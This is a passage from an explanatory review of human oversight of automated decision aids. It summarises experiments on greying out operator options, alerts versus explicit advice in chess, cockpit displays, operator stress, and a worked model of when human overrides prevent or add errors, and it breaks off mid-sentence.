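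Six actions then appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven seconds to choose. One group could select any of the six, while for the other groups the software greyed out the actions it did not recommend, leaving four, two or one. The researchers simulated the AI, so its advice was perfect. In each of the nine scored rounds, exactly one action saved the drone, and participants could always select it. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash, so Faas and colleagues could ask every participant about responsibility after a failure.

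People with one selectable action could therefore only press the right button or do nothing and crash. Faas and colleagues consider such a job realistic, even though one could question why it needs a person, because laws such as the EU's AI Act require people to oversee high-risk systems, and some of those people may end up only approving recommendations.

| Measure | The one-action group compared with the others |
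|---|---|
| Accuracy | Higher than with two, four or six actions |
| Decision time | Shorter than with two, four or six |
| Task load (mental demand and time pressure) | Lower than with four or six; no significant difference from two |
| Perceived autonomy | Lower than with two, four or six |
| Meaningfulness of the task | Lower than with two or six; no significant difference from four |
| Motivation | No significant difference |

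The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in accuracy or speed. Having a choice seems to have mattered more than the number of actions offered.

Participants answered the questions about autonomy and meaning after rounds 1, 5, 9 and 10. The next table gives the estimated gap between each other group and the one-action group on a seven-point scale. A positive number means people with more actions felt more autonomous or found the task more meaningful.

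| Measure and group | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, two actions | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Autonomy, four actions | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Autonomy, six actions | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Meaning, two actions | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Meaning, four actions | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Meaning, six actions | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

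None of the gaps was significant after the first round, and all were larger later, but they did not grow steadily. For people with two actions, the gap in autonomy peaked at round 5 and then shrank. The figures for round 10 need some caution because every participant had just crashed a drone, and people with one action had crashed it by pressing the only button they were allowed.

Faas and colleagues expect a loss of meaning to reduce motivation eventually, as research on other kinds of work has found, but participants worked with the system for only about ten minutes, which was too short to test this. They also faced ten emergencies in that time, whereas a real overseer would go for long periods with nothing to do. Those idle periods might make a lack of choice feel either worse or unimportant.

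### What the drone experiment can't show about accuracy

The one-action group was more accurate because the experiment always made the only live button the correct one. Anyone who pressed it in time was right, even if they hadn't looked at the video. The study therefore can't show what happens when a system withholds the correct action. With one selectable action, an error by the AI would have caused a crash that no participant could prevent.

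More surprisingly, cutting the choice from six actions to two did not significantly improve accuracy. This is probably because the incorrect options that Faas and colleagues kept were the ones people in an earlier study had picked most often, so the software mostly removed mistakes that few participants would have made anyway. For example, greying out "fly lower" does little to help someone hesitating between "fly higher" and "land immediately".

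Practice may also have mattered. In a separate analysis, people with six actions were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two in the first round, but the estimated difference had almost disappeared by round 9. The people with six actions may have learned for themselves which ones to ignore.

Among participants who had at least two actions to choose from, each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with about five percentage points more accuracy in their decisions. The order of events is a good reason to doubt that feeling autonomous caused the higher accuracy. Participants learned whether they had saved the drone before they filled in the questionnaire, and one of its two questions on autonomy asked whether they could make decisions about preventing crashes independently. Someone who had just prevented a crash would be more likely to agree. Skill could also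 have raised both scores. Feeling autonomous was not necessary for accuracy, since the group that felt least autonomous was the most accurate.

### Keeping every action that scores close to the best

A real AI's advice is imperfect, so a designer who wants to restrict the operator has to decide which actions to remove. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, use a rule based on the AI's own scores. The AI scores every action, the software rescales those scores to run from 0 to 1, and the person may choose any action whose score is within a margin of the best:

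$$\text{keep action } a \text{ if } q(a) \geq q_{\text{best}} - \varepsilon$$

Here, $q(a)$ is the rescaled score of an action and $\varepsilon$ is the margin.

Suppose the drone's software scores the pad at 1.0, the depot at 0.9, the garden at 0.4 and the field at 0. With a margin of 0.15, an option needs a score of at least 1.0 − 0.15 = 0.85, so the operator can choose only the pad or the depot. A margin of 0.6 would also allow the garden. A margin of 0 would leave only the pad, and a margin of 1 would allow all four options. Designers can therefore set the margin to give the operator anything from a single compulsory option to a free choice among all of them.

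Under this rule, the size of the set changes with the situation. If the AI rates one action far above the rest, the person gets one option, and if it rates five actions almost equally, the person gets five. The full version also adds a small random amount to every score except the best, so that a slight change in the margin causes only a slight change in average performance. This allows an efficient search for the best margin, which tests a few widely spaced margins, discards ranges that do badly and looks more closely at the rest.

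If the software rescales the scores afresh in each situation, it can forbid options that are almost as good as the best one. Original values of 100, 90, 40 and 0 become 1.0, 0.9, 0.4 and 0, but so do values of 100, 99.9, 99.4 and 99. The operator would lose the same two options in both cases, although in the second case there is little reason to forbid any of the four plans. A designer could avoid this by also checking the original scores.

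### How 1,600 people played the wildfire game

Straitouri and colleagues tested the rule on a game in which players try to stop a fire spreading through a forest of 100 squares. At each step, the player puts out one burning square, and then the fire spreads at random to some healthy squares next to those still burning. Small fires burn out sooner, and squares with more trees catch fire more easily. The best move is often unclear, because a large fire beside a few trees may matter less than a small one beside many.

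1,600 people played ten games each, with margins ranging from 0 to 1. The AI, a neural network trained on the game, played much better than people did on their own. Players could select only the burning squares that the rule had kept. With the best margin, around 0.1, their average reward was 29.65 per cent higher than that of unaided players and 2.31 per cent higher than that of the AI alone.

The comparison with the AI is more interesting, because someone who just copied the AI would also beat unaided people but would only equal the AI. To beat it, people must have made some choices that were better than its top choice. A small margin lets people depart from that top choice only when the AI's scores are close, which is when its ranking is least informative. The AI can rule out bad moves and leave the person to choose among moves with nearly equal scores.

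However, the gain over the AI is small, and Straitouri and colleagues appear to have picked the best margin using the same games that measured its benefit. Picking the highest of many noisy averages tends to overstate the benefit, so 2.31 per cent may be somewhat too high. The gain over unaided players is too large for this to matter much.

In principle, a system with the best margin does no worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, because a margin of 1 gives the person full control and a margin of 0 follows the AI. This holds only under the conditions in which the designers found the margin. If the drone company switches to a new battery for which its software estimates range incorrectly, the old margin may exclude the right plan.

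This experiment is better evidence than the drone study that restriction can improve decisions, since the AI could be wrong. But it used one toy game with discrete moves, and Straitouri and colleagues describe data on moves and scores, not on how much control players felt they had. The players might have shown the same loss of autonomy as Faas and colleagues' participants, at least in the many situations where the rule would leave only one burning square. Straitouri and colleagues also applied the same margin in every situation, but a system might do better with a wide margin where its AI is weak and a narrow one where it is strong.

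### Strict sets and sets the user may leave

Letting people choose outside a restricted set of options seems sensible if the set might lack the right answer. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested this with 2,751 people, who sorted pictures into 16 categories such as animals and vehicles. Working alone, people were right 76.0 per cent of the time and an image classifier 84.8 per cent.

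The classifier offered a set of possible answers for each picture, built by a method called conformal prediction. Designers choose how often the set should contain the right answer, such as in about 95 per cent of cases, and the method finds how plausible an answer must be for inclusion to achieve this on examples with known answers. Applying the same threshold to new cases gives roughly the same success rate, provided that they resemble the examples.

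Participants had to choose from the set in the strict version, while in the lenient version they could also select "Other" and give a different answer. The strict version led to higher accuracy across the full range of competitive settings, even though it guaranteed an error whenever the right answer was missing from the set.

Letting people choose an answer outside the set they are offered can make them less accurate. If the sets contain the right answer for 95 pictures out of 100, choosing outside them can help with at most five pictures but can do harm with the other 95. Someone who corrects two of those five but wrongly leaves the set four times is worse off for having the option. To benefit, she has to know when the set is wrong, and people often don't.

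The same reasoning shows the limit of a strict set:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{right answer in set}) \times P(\text{user picks it, given that it is there})$$

Suppose the set contains the right answer 95 per cent of the time, and users find it in 92 per cent of those cases. They will then be right 87.4 per cent of the time, which is more accurate than either the person or the classifier alone. Longer sets can lower accuracy. If they contain the right answer 99 per cent of the time, but the extra answers confuse people so that they find it in only 85 per cent of those cases, accuracy falls to about 84.2 per cent. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that people were more accurate with smaller sets, except on very easy pictures.

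People in the picture experiment and the wildfire game had little reason to know anything the software didn't. The drone's operator might know that a crane went up beside the landing pad this morning, so the picture experiment probably understates how useful an "Other" button would be to her. Average accuracy is also the wrong measure when some errors are much worse than others, and a mislabelled photograph does far less harm than a drone that comes down in a street.

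### Why people want to refuse or adjust

Being able to refuse also affects whether people use a system at all. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, let people choose between an imperfect algorithm's forecasts and their own. Participants were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. This held even when they could make only small changes, and allowing larger ones made little difference. People seemed to want some control over the forecast rather than as much as possible.

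The result resembles the drone experiment, where two actions did about as much for perceived autonomy as six. Designers could use both findings to limit operators to small corrections without losing their cooperation. Faas and colleagues point out that a company could also use them to give people a pseudo-choice, one with no practical importance. High perceived control is therefore not evidence that an override works, since letting an operator move the landing point by a metre might make her feel in control while doing nothing about a crane that blocks the whole roof.

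People who cannot openly reject a system's decisions may work around them. Faas and colleagues describe a case study of loan officers whose job was to enter applicants' details into an AI system and pass on its decisions. Some began to manipulate the details to get the decisions they wanted. A log of that system would show no overrides and would contain false data, which is worse than a record of honest disagreement.

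Operators who can refuse a system's advice don't necessarily refuse the right advice. Hilburn, Westin and Borst studied this in air traffic control, including in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks like They Think?* (2014). They gave experienced controllers advice that seemed to come from a computer. Some of it was a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solution to the same traffic conflict, and some was a colleague's different solution. Controllers more often accepted advice that matched their own solutions, and they agreed with it more strongly and responded to it faster.

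Both kinds of advice could resolve the conflict, so a controller who rejected a colleague's solution wasn't necessarily preventing an error. She might turn one aircraft left where the computer had proposed turning the other right. Some of these refusals are needless overrides, although a familiar plan has an advantage if the controller has to monitor it and repair it later. Designers could probably raise acceptance by offering plans in the controller's own style, but this would lose part of the benefit of a second opinion, because a plan that resembles hers is likely to share her mistakes.

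Training might reduce the loss in performance when people can choose whether to use an aid. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025) had people judge the movement patterns of ships with help from a machine-learning aid. At first, participants had to collect plenty of evidence and use the aid often. When they could decide for themselves, they did both less than the training had required, but they still performed better than in trials without the aid. The comparison with unaided trials doesn't establish that free choice was better than continuing to require these behaviors. An older experiment that Faas and colleagues cite found that people who always saw an AI's advice felt less autonomous but performed better than people who decided each time whether to reveal it.

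### Alerts and explicit moves in chess

A warning without advice avoids the problem of refusal because it proposes no plan. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared warnings with explicit advice in an experiment described in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*. About 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with official master titles, played full games. In some games, an AI showed them the best move at some critical moments. In others, it told them only that the moment was critical, and in the rest they had no help.

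Both kinds of help improved results overall. Players who saw the best move did better on that move than players who received only an alert, but on the following moves, without advice, they took longer and made more mistakes. Players who received an alert slowed down and thought harder, which improved both the critical move and the moves after it.

With alerts alone, strong players got more than 70 per cent of the benefit of being told which move to make. Weaker players gained less and often needed the move itself, because an alert points to a problem without giving a person the skill to solve it. The person also needs time to work out a response, and Poulidis and colleagues accept that a pilot about to collide with another aircraft should get an instruction.

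They think explicit moves interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort, and one participant admitted to having "got lazy". There is another possible explanation, which is that the best move led to positions the player didn't know how to handle. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, give evidence for it. A chess engine normally recommends the move that would be best if the player continued perfectly. Narayanan and colleagues instead choose the move with the best expected result given how a player of that strength is likely to continue:

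$$a = \arg\max_{a'} Q^{\text{human}}(s,a')$$

Here, $s$ is the position and $Q^{\text{human}}(s,a')$ is the expected result of playing move $a'$ and then letting the person finish the game. A model trained on 256 million positions from online games estimates this result.

In the experiment, 20 players finished 600 games, each starting just after an imposed move. This was either a typical human move, the engine's best move or an adapted move, chosen to suit how the player was likely to continue. For players rated below 2000, roughly the level of a strong club player, adapted moves led to significantly better results than either of the others. Above that level, they did no better than the engine's moves. Because every move was imposed, laziness after accepting advice can't explain the difference between the engine's moves and the adapted ones, so the positions after the engine's moves must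 have been harder to play.

The effect in ordinary play is much smaller than this experiment suggests. Narayanan and colleagues selected positions where they predicted an advantage of at least 20 percentage points. In simulations from random positions, the advantage over the engine's move was a little over 2 points for weak players and about 0.3 for very strong ones. The advantage also depended on how often the AI intervened. If the AI made most of the moves, the engine's choices were better because the player's weaknesses mattered less.

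By the same principle, the best recommendation for a drone depends on who will carry out the rest of the plan. A narrow landing pad may be ideal for the autopilot but a poor suggestion if the operator has to land by hand. In that case, a wider field should score higher.

### Status and command displays when the aid is wrong

The chess programs almost never recommended a bad move, but cockpit aids sometimes do. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, studied pilots whose aircraft was collecting ice. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite responses, so a wrong diagnosis may make things worse. One group of pilots had a status display, which showed information about the icing, another had a command display, which gave instructions for responding to it, and a baseline group had neither. Each group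 had nine pilots, and each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches.

Accurate information from either display helped pilots deal with the ice. When the information was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots without one, especially with commands and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

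A plausible explanation for the difference is that a command lets the pilot skip a step that a status message leaves to her. During that step, she may notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit how the aircraft is behaving. But the status display did harm too, so showing information instead of orders isn't enough. The size of the difference is also uncertain, with only nine pilots in a group.

### When restriction helps and when it is dangerous

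Restricting operators' options is most likely to help when the remaining set almost always includes a good action and the software removes actions that operators would otherwise choose by mistake. The wildfire game met both conditions. The drone experiment, which cut six actions to two, met only the first, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A restricted set is also more useful when time is short, if operators have seen it often enough to choose from it quickly.

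A strict set becomes dangerous when the operator knows something that the software does not. Suppose the drone's software offers only the pad and the depot, but a crane is blocking the pad and a headwind that the software underestimated has put the depot out of reach. The operator can see that the garden would still work, but its button is greyed out. If the software had only made a recommendation, she could have chosen the garden and might have saved the drone. The company may still record her as the person who chose the pad.

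Average accuracy in testing is a poor measure of this danger because the most serious omissions occur in situations the tests did not cover. A method that keeps the right answer in the set 95 per cent of the time on ordinary days may be less reliable on the first day of an unusual storm. The same omission can also affect every drone in a fleet at once, whereas ten operators choosing freely would probably make different mistakes.

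Designers could compromise between a locked set of options and an inviting "Other" button by showing the two best plans first and letting the operator reach the rest by entering a fact the software lacks, such as "pad blocked". This would discourage operators from leaving the set without a reason and would give the software the missing information. None of the experiments on restricted sets tested such a design, and the extra step would take seconds that an operator with seven seconds might not have. In the drone experiment, rejecting the only available action resulted in a crash. When there is no time for the extra step, refusing every option should at least trigger the safest fallback the drone has left.

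## Operator stress when choice and control are limited

An operator has good reason to feel stressed when her screen greys out the plan she believes in, especially if she will get the blame for a crash. But having fewer decisions could also make her job easier. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers have to measure stress separately from several similar states.

### Stress, workload, fatigue and frustration

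Workload is how much of an operator's mental and physical capacity a task uses. Stress is her response to a situation that seems threatening or more than she can cope with. Fatigue is a drop in her ability or willingness to keep going, and frustration is the annoyance of being unable to reach a goal.

Stress is different from workload, fatigue and frustration. An operator watching a drone sink toward a road after its radio link has failed may be under severe stress even though she has almost nothing to do. Checking six landing proposals a minute is a high workload, but an operator may enjoy it. A quiet night shift can exhaust an operator without alarming her, and a greyed-out button can frustrate her even when she is wide awake.

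In the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a widely used workload questionnaire, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. Researchers usually combine the six ratings into one score. Stress has no scale of its own and appears only as one of several feelings in the frustration question. If a new display cuts mental demand by 60 points on a 100-point scale and changes nothing else, the simple average falls by 10 points, even though the operator is as stressed as before.

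| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | How demanding and frustrating the whole task felt | Stress or fatigue separately, or the moment when workload peaked |
| Questionnaires on stress or fatigue | How tense, worried or tired people say they are | Changes that people don't notice or won't admit |
| Heart rate | Physical effort or arousal from moment to moment | Whether stress, workload, excitement or movement raised it |
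| Heart-rate variability (variation in the time between beats) | A change in the body's regulation of the heart, often a fall under stress or mental effort | Which of these caused the fall, since breathing, posture and fatigue also affect it |
| Skin conductance (which rises with sweating) | Arousal within a few seconds of an event | Whether the person is stressed, frustrated or pleasantly excited |

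Combining several signals doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Shared Autonomy*, built software to estimate the state of a person steering two robot arms from her face, pulse, breathing and arm movements. Operators labelled their own states while watching recordings of their work, and the software's estimates matched those labels only 25.9 per cent of the time. Operators were focused for most of the task, so guessing "focused" every time would probably have been more accurate.

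A comparison model that used physiological signals alone identified 99 per cent of the stressed moments but was right only 7.7 per cent of the time overall, apparently because it classed almost everything as stress. Facial expressions could also be misleading, since some operators looked tense when they were concentrating well and others kept smiling when they were confused.

### Why control might reduce stress

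Robert Karasek's 1979 demand-control model explains strain at work by how much a job demands and by its decision latitude, meaning how far workers can use their skills and decide what to do. It predicts the most strain in jobs with high demands and little latitude. Jobs with high demands and plenty of latitude are "active", and jobs with little of either are "passive".

A drone operator who has to answer six proposals a minute, with "accept" as the only button, has a high-strain job. But if the software also removes most of the decisions, her job may become passive instead. So the model doesn't predict that restricting an operator's options will always raise stress. In Faas and colleagues' experiment with drone emergencies, people who could select only one action felt less autonomous than people who had four or six to choose from, but they also had a lower task load. Faas and colleagues also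 measured stress but did not report the results in their paper.

Stress may also depend more on perceived control than on actual control. Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, separated the two in an experiment with 168 people. They gave 50 participants unpleasant electric shocks and bursts of noise, which stopped early if the participant pressed the right key in time. Another 80 received shocks and noise for matching lengths of time and were told that the correct key would work, but their keys did nothing. The remaining 38 received neither shocks nor noise.

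Because the durations were matched, a difference between the two shocked groups can't come from one having had more shocks. Participants also rated their control five times during the task, and how these ratings changed predicted their emotional reactions beyond whether they actually had control. However, Meier and colleagues could assign people a working key but not a feeling of control, so being less upset may have made people feel more in control, rather than the reverse.

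If perceived control is what calms people, a stop button that does nothing could lower an operator's stress until the day she needs it.

### Felt control in a wheel-stopping game

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Fielder, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Sense of control buffers against stress*. Participants played an online game in which they pressed a key to stop a spinning wheel in the right place. At intervals they rated their control, stress and the difficulty of the game, each from 0 to 100. The first study had 473 players and the second 201.

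Among people who found the game equally difficult, those who felt 10 points less in control reported about 1.3 points more stress in the first study and 3.3 points more in the second. People who found the game 10 points more difficult reported 3.8 points more stress in the first study and 3.2 points more in the second. The link between control and stress remained when Fielder and colleagues also adjusted for how often people won, so performance alone didn't explain it.

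These figures are correlations, and stress may also make people feel less in control. People with more symptoms of anxiety or depression tended to report both less control and more stress, so a person's general state of mind could explain part of the link.

Fielder and colleagues base their causal claim on a different comparison. In the second study, the 201 players played an easy version of the game that got easier as it went on, while another 94 people watched relaxing landscape videos. Everyone then prepared for a stressful task. Some had ten minutes to plan a speech that judges would supposedly watch on video, while others had to memorise a bread recipe for a quiz. Stress rose by 12.8 points among the players and by 20.6 among the video watchers. When participants learned that they didn't have to do the task, stress fell by 20.0 and 13.9 points respectively.

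This is better evidence of cause than the correlations, because the game came before the stressful task. But Fielder and colleagues ran the conditions one after another and describe no random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Unlike the video group, the players also had repeated successes with money at stake. Nobody in the second study played a hard, low-control version, so the benefit could have come from control, success or doing something active. Stress was also only self-reported.

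The results apply only partly to autonomous systems. The studies involved no AI, and players could control every version of the wheel, though some versions took more skill. No player lost the power to refuse something. The studies suggest that difficulty and people's sense of control are separately linked to stress, so a designer who measures only workload could miss part of the problem.

The results also suggest that the stakes matter. Some players in the second study could lose a £3 bonus on one randomly chosen round, while others earned a penny for each success. The players who could lose the bonus reported about 9 points more stress, the same increase the model would predict from a 29-point drop in felt control. An operator responsible for a drone above a road has far more to lose, and the fear of blame might affect her more than having an option removed.

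### Supervising four drones with different amounts of help

Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, measured stress in people supervising autonomous drones. Their analysis covered 41 people, more than half of whom had never used a drone. In each five-minute simulated mission, a participant watched video from four drones and classified the people the drones found as friendly, enemy or neutral. The drones flew themselves and found 24 targets per mission, about one every 12 seconds. Each participant completed one mission with each of four levels of help, in varying order, then filled in a distress questionnaire and the NASA-TLX.

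| Condition | What the software did after finding a target | Distress | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Left the participant to choose a label | 10.12 | 61.17 |
| Advice | Suggested a label, which the participant still had to select | 10.58 | 60.78 |
| Consent | Filled in a label for the participant to confirm or change | 7.43 | 54.04 |
| Veto | Chose and confirmed a label, which the participant could change | 8.04 | 52.56 |

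Distress and workload were significantly lower with consent or veto than with manual control or advice. Manual control and advice did not differ significantly from each other, nor did consent and veto.

The comparison of advice with consent is the most informative. Participants in both conditions saw the same kind of suggestion and were equally free to disagree with it, but with consent the software had already filled in the menu. Average distress was about 3 points lower with consent. Saving a step for each target seems to matter a lot when a new one arrives every 12 seconds.

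In the "veto" condition, the software acted first and participants could correct it afterwards with no deadline, so they mostly checked its decisions. Some disliked this, including one who wrote, "I did not like not having any control and just reviewing." Distress was slightly higher than in the consent condition. Rebensky and colleagues suggest this may be because participants were responsible for the software's decisions, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

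Participants could change a label in all four conditions, so the study did not test what happens when people are unable to refuse. The conditions differed in how much work a decision took and whether the software waited for it. The researchers also excluded six people with extreme scores for trust or distrust. They measured distrust by how often participants took pictures themselves, so some of those excluded may have been the people most uncomfortable leaving the work to the drones.

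*The role of agent autonomy in using decision support systems at work* (Ulfert, Antoni and Ellwart, 2022) found no evidence that highly autonomous decision support raised stress. This fits the drone results, although a lack of evidence doesn't prove that there is no effect.

### A robot swarm and two robot arms

Software can also lower stress by reducing how often the operator has to intervene. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 18 volunteers direct a swarm of robots dealing with emergencies such as fires and injured people. They planned the work both manually and with a system that drafted plans for them to check and adjust. With the system, the average number of interventions fell from 3.49 to 0.79, and every volunteer's peak heart rate was lower.

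Heart rate and skin conductance rose together when something went wrong, such as when the robots couldn't find what they needed and the volunteer had to direct a search. Both stayed fairly steady when the robots could carry out a task right away. This fits the idea that unexpected problems are stressful, but the volunteers were also busier at those moments, which could raise both signals by itself.

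The size of the benefit is unclear. The paper's abstract reports a 49 per cent reduction in "physiological stress", but the results section gives that figure for the NASA-TLX, which measures workload, and reports an 11.2 per cent reduction in stress. The text also describes a fall from 2.6 to 2.3 as a questionnaire result, while the caption of the graph showing it describes it as skin conductance. It seems safe to conclude that the volunteers found the work easier with the system, but not that their stress halved.

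The easiest solution would be to stop asking the operator at all, but when Chen and colleagues removed human checking from the system, their score for the quality of its plans fell from 9.8 to 5.9.

In Liang and colleagues' study, workload, negative feelings and sense of control did not vary together. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, remotely steered two robot arms to pick up and assemble small objects. One group worked without help. In the other two, the machine sometimes took over an arm, moved it toward an object and then handed it back. The positions of objects triggered this help in one group and the operator's estimated state in the other. The table gives the percentage of labels that recorded stress, frustration, fatigue or sadness, and the average ratings of control and workload on a scale of 0 to 10.

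| Measure | No help | Help based on position | Help based on estimated state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for bad states | 13.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Overall control | 5.80 | 6.50 | 7.40 |
| Mental workload in the first task | 4.30 | 5.90 | 6.20 |

Participants who had assistance recorded fewer bad states and felt more in control, although the machine sometimes took control of an arm from them. They also reported a higher mental workload in the first task, which Liang and colleagues attributed to learning how the machine behaved. Participants concentrating on the camera view overlooked on-screen messages about the assistance, and some conflicts over control followed.

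These are averages without significance tests, and differences between groups of ten could easily be due to chance. The software's estimates were also too inaccurate to credit any benefit in the third group to recognising stress correctly.

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), twenty-four people steered a robot arm with a joystick while the machine blended its own commands with theirs. As the machine's share increased, the arm tended to take a shorter path, but people felt less in control of it. Collier and colleagues did not measure stress.

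The two studies measured different things, which may explain the contradiction. Collier and colleagues asked whether the arm moved as the person wanted, while Liang and colleagues' ratings included mastery of the task. An operator may feel she has mastered a task even though the arm doesn't do exactly what she tells it to.

### When choosing and monitoring are stressful too

Giving an operator more options may increase her sense of control, but she also has to compare them. Suppose that showing all four landing plans instead of one raises a drone operator's felt control by 20 points and the difficulty of her task by 10. Fielder and colleagues' estimates then give these changes in stress:

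$$\text{First study: } (-0.13 \times 20) + (0.38 \times 10) = +1.2$$

$$\text{Second study: } (-0.33 \times 20) + (0.32 \times 10) = -3.4$$

The same design change is associated with slightly more stress under the first estimate and less under the second. Correlations from a game can't predict what would happen in a control room, but the example shows why adding options could raise or lower stress. Requiring approval for more actions could also do either, since it gives an operator more authority but also more to check.

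People may not use extra control when they have it. Collier and colleagues also gave participants a dial to set the machine's share of the steering at any time. In two-thirds of the trials, nobody changed the setting while steering, and in just over half, the average setting stayed at or close to the initial 50 per cent. They think adjusting the dial during the task took too much mental effort. Some people may also have been satisfied with the initial setting or assumed it was the recommended one.

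Operators can find their work stressful even when the system makes the decisions, because they may still have to watch for failures. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, describes a classic study in which even highly motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. It also links jobs with a lot of monitoring and little direct activity to high stress and poor health, citing work by Warm and colleagues.

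Monitoring can be demanding, even though it looks like a passive job in Karasek's model. The operator has to stay ready for a failure that may never come, and she is responsible if she misses it. In Rebensky and colleagues' study, missions lasted only five minutes and targets kept appearing, so participants never had to watch an uneventful screen for hours. The low distress they reported when the software made the decisions might not last through a real shift.

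None of these experiments on supervised machines compared stress in operators who could reject a plan and operators who couldn't, with workload held equal. A direct test would show both groups the same recommendations at the same pace but let only one group reject them. Some recommendations would need to be wrong, because being unable to reject them probably matters most to operators who can see a mistake coming. The evidence so far is stronger for reducing unnecessary work than for offering any particular number of options.

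### How stress affects reliance

Stress could make operators accept a machine's advice too readily. It impairs the prefrontal cortex, which helps direct attention and combine information, so people may fall back on quick, intuitive decisions. In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf (2023) therefore expected stressed people to rely more on an AI. They tested 80 people at the US Naval Postgraduate School, nearly all of them active-duty military.

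Half the participants went through the Trier Social Stress Test, a standard laboratory method that causes stress by having others judge people's performance, and half did a milder version. All then had to predict the next number in a sequence. They made a choice, saw an AI's advice and made a final choice. Two AIs took turns giving advice. One was right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, although participants had heard that both were about 90 per cent reliable. McGuire and Bernkopf measured reliance as how often people switched to the AI's answer when it disagreed with their own.

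The stress test raised both anxiety and cortisol, a stress hormone, but had no significant overall effect on reliance on the AI. People relied more on the better AI whether or not they were stressed.

McGuire and Bernkopf found an effect of stress only when they analysed the 63 men separately, and it depended on whether the men knew they were earning 40 cents for each correct answer. Every participant earned this, but only half knew it during the task. Among men who didn't know, those under high stress relied less on the better AI than those under low stress. The highly stressed men followed it only 10 percentage points more often than the worse AI. Among highly stressed men who knew about the money, the gap was 27 points. Stress may therefore make it harder to tell good advice from bad, unless people have a reason to pay attention.

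This result needs to be replicated because it comes from one subgroup split across four conditions and was only narrowly significant. Participants had also practised with both AIs before the stress test, so some may already have decided how far to rely on each. The experiment does not support the prediction that stressed operators will accept whatever the machine proposes.

McGuire and Bernkopf, however, cite an earlier study by Rice and Keller in which time pressure did increase reliance. Even a calm operator with seven seconds to decide may accept a bad plan because she can't check it in time. Making her feel more in control wouldn't fix that, but an earlier warning might give her enough time to check.

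Stress may also affect how long people take to reject an AI's advice. Stressed participants who knew about the money took longer to reject advice than to accept it. Decisions in this number game took only about a second, so the delay was trivial. If the same happens with harder decisions, a veto window based on how quickly operators accept good proposals will be too short for rejecting bad ones.

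## When a human override prevents errors and when it adds them

Whether an operator's overrides make a system safer depends on how often the system is wrong, how many of those errors she corrects, and how often she replaces a correct decision with a wrong one.

### The error rate of a system with an operator

Suppose a system makes the wrong decision with probability $e$. When it is wrong, its operator catches and corrects the error with probability $d$. When it is right, she overrides it and makes the outcome wrong with probability $f$. The error rate of the two together is

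$$E = e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

The first term covers the system errors the operator misses, and the second covers the errors she adds. Needless but harmless overrides, such as an air traffic controller replacing one safe solution with another, don't count toward $f$.

The operator lowers the error rate only if she removes more errors than she adds, which means that $ed$ must be larger than $(1-e)f$. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

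$$e > \frac{f}{d+f}$$

The table shows what happens to 1,000 decisions when a hypothetical operator corrects 60 per cent of a system's errors ($d = 0.6$) and turns 5 per cent of its correct decisions into errors ($f = 0.05$). It compares a system that errs 10 per cent of the time with one that errs 2 per cent of the time.

| | System with 10% errors | System with 2% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 100 | 20 |
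| Errors the operator corrects | 60 | 12 |
| Errors the operator misses | 40 | 8 |
| Errors the operator adds | 45 | 49 |
| Total errors with the operator | 85 (8.5%) | 57 (5.7%) |

She works the same way with both systems, but she improves the first slightly and makes the second almost three times as error-prone. Her break-even point is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7 per cent.

The break-even point depends only on the ratio of $d$ to $f$. This operator is 12 times as likely to correct a wrong decision as to spoil a right one. A system with a 2 per cent error rate makes 49 right decisions for every wrong one, so the ratio would have to exceed 49 for her overrides to prevent more errors than they add. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it would have to exceed 999.

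Designers can avoid this problem by sending the operator only the doubtful decisions. Suppose the system with 2 per cent errors flags 100 of its 1,000 decisions as uncertain, and 15 of those are wrong. The operator reviews only these 100, corrects 9 errors and adds about 4. The total falls from 20 errors to about 15, whereas reviewing everything would have raised it to 57. This works because the error rate among the decisions she sees is 15 per cent, well above her break-even point. It fails if the system assigns high confidence to its wrong decisions.

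### Weighting the two kinds of error by harm

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they rarely are. If an uncorrected system error does harm $H_{\text{miss}}$ and an error added by the operator does harm $H_{\text{add}}$, she reduces the total harm when

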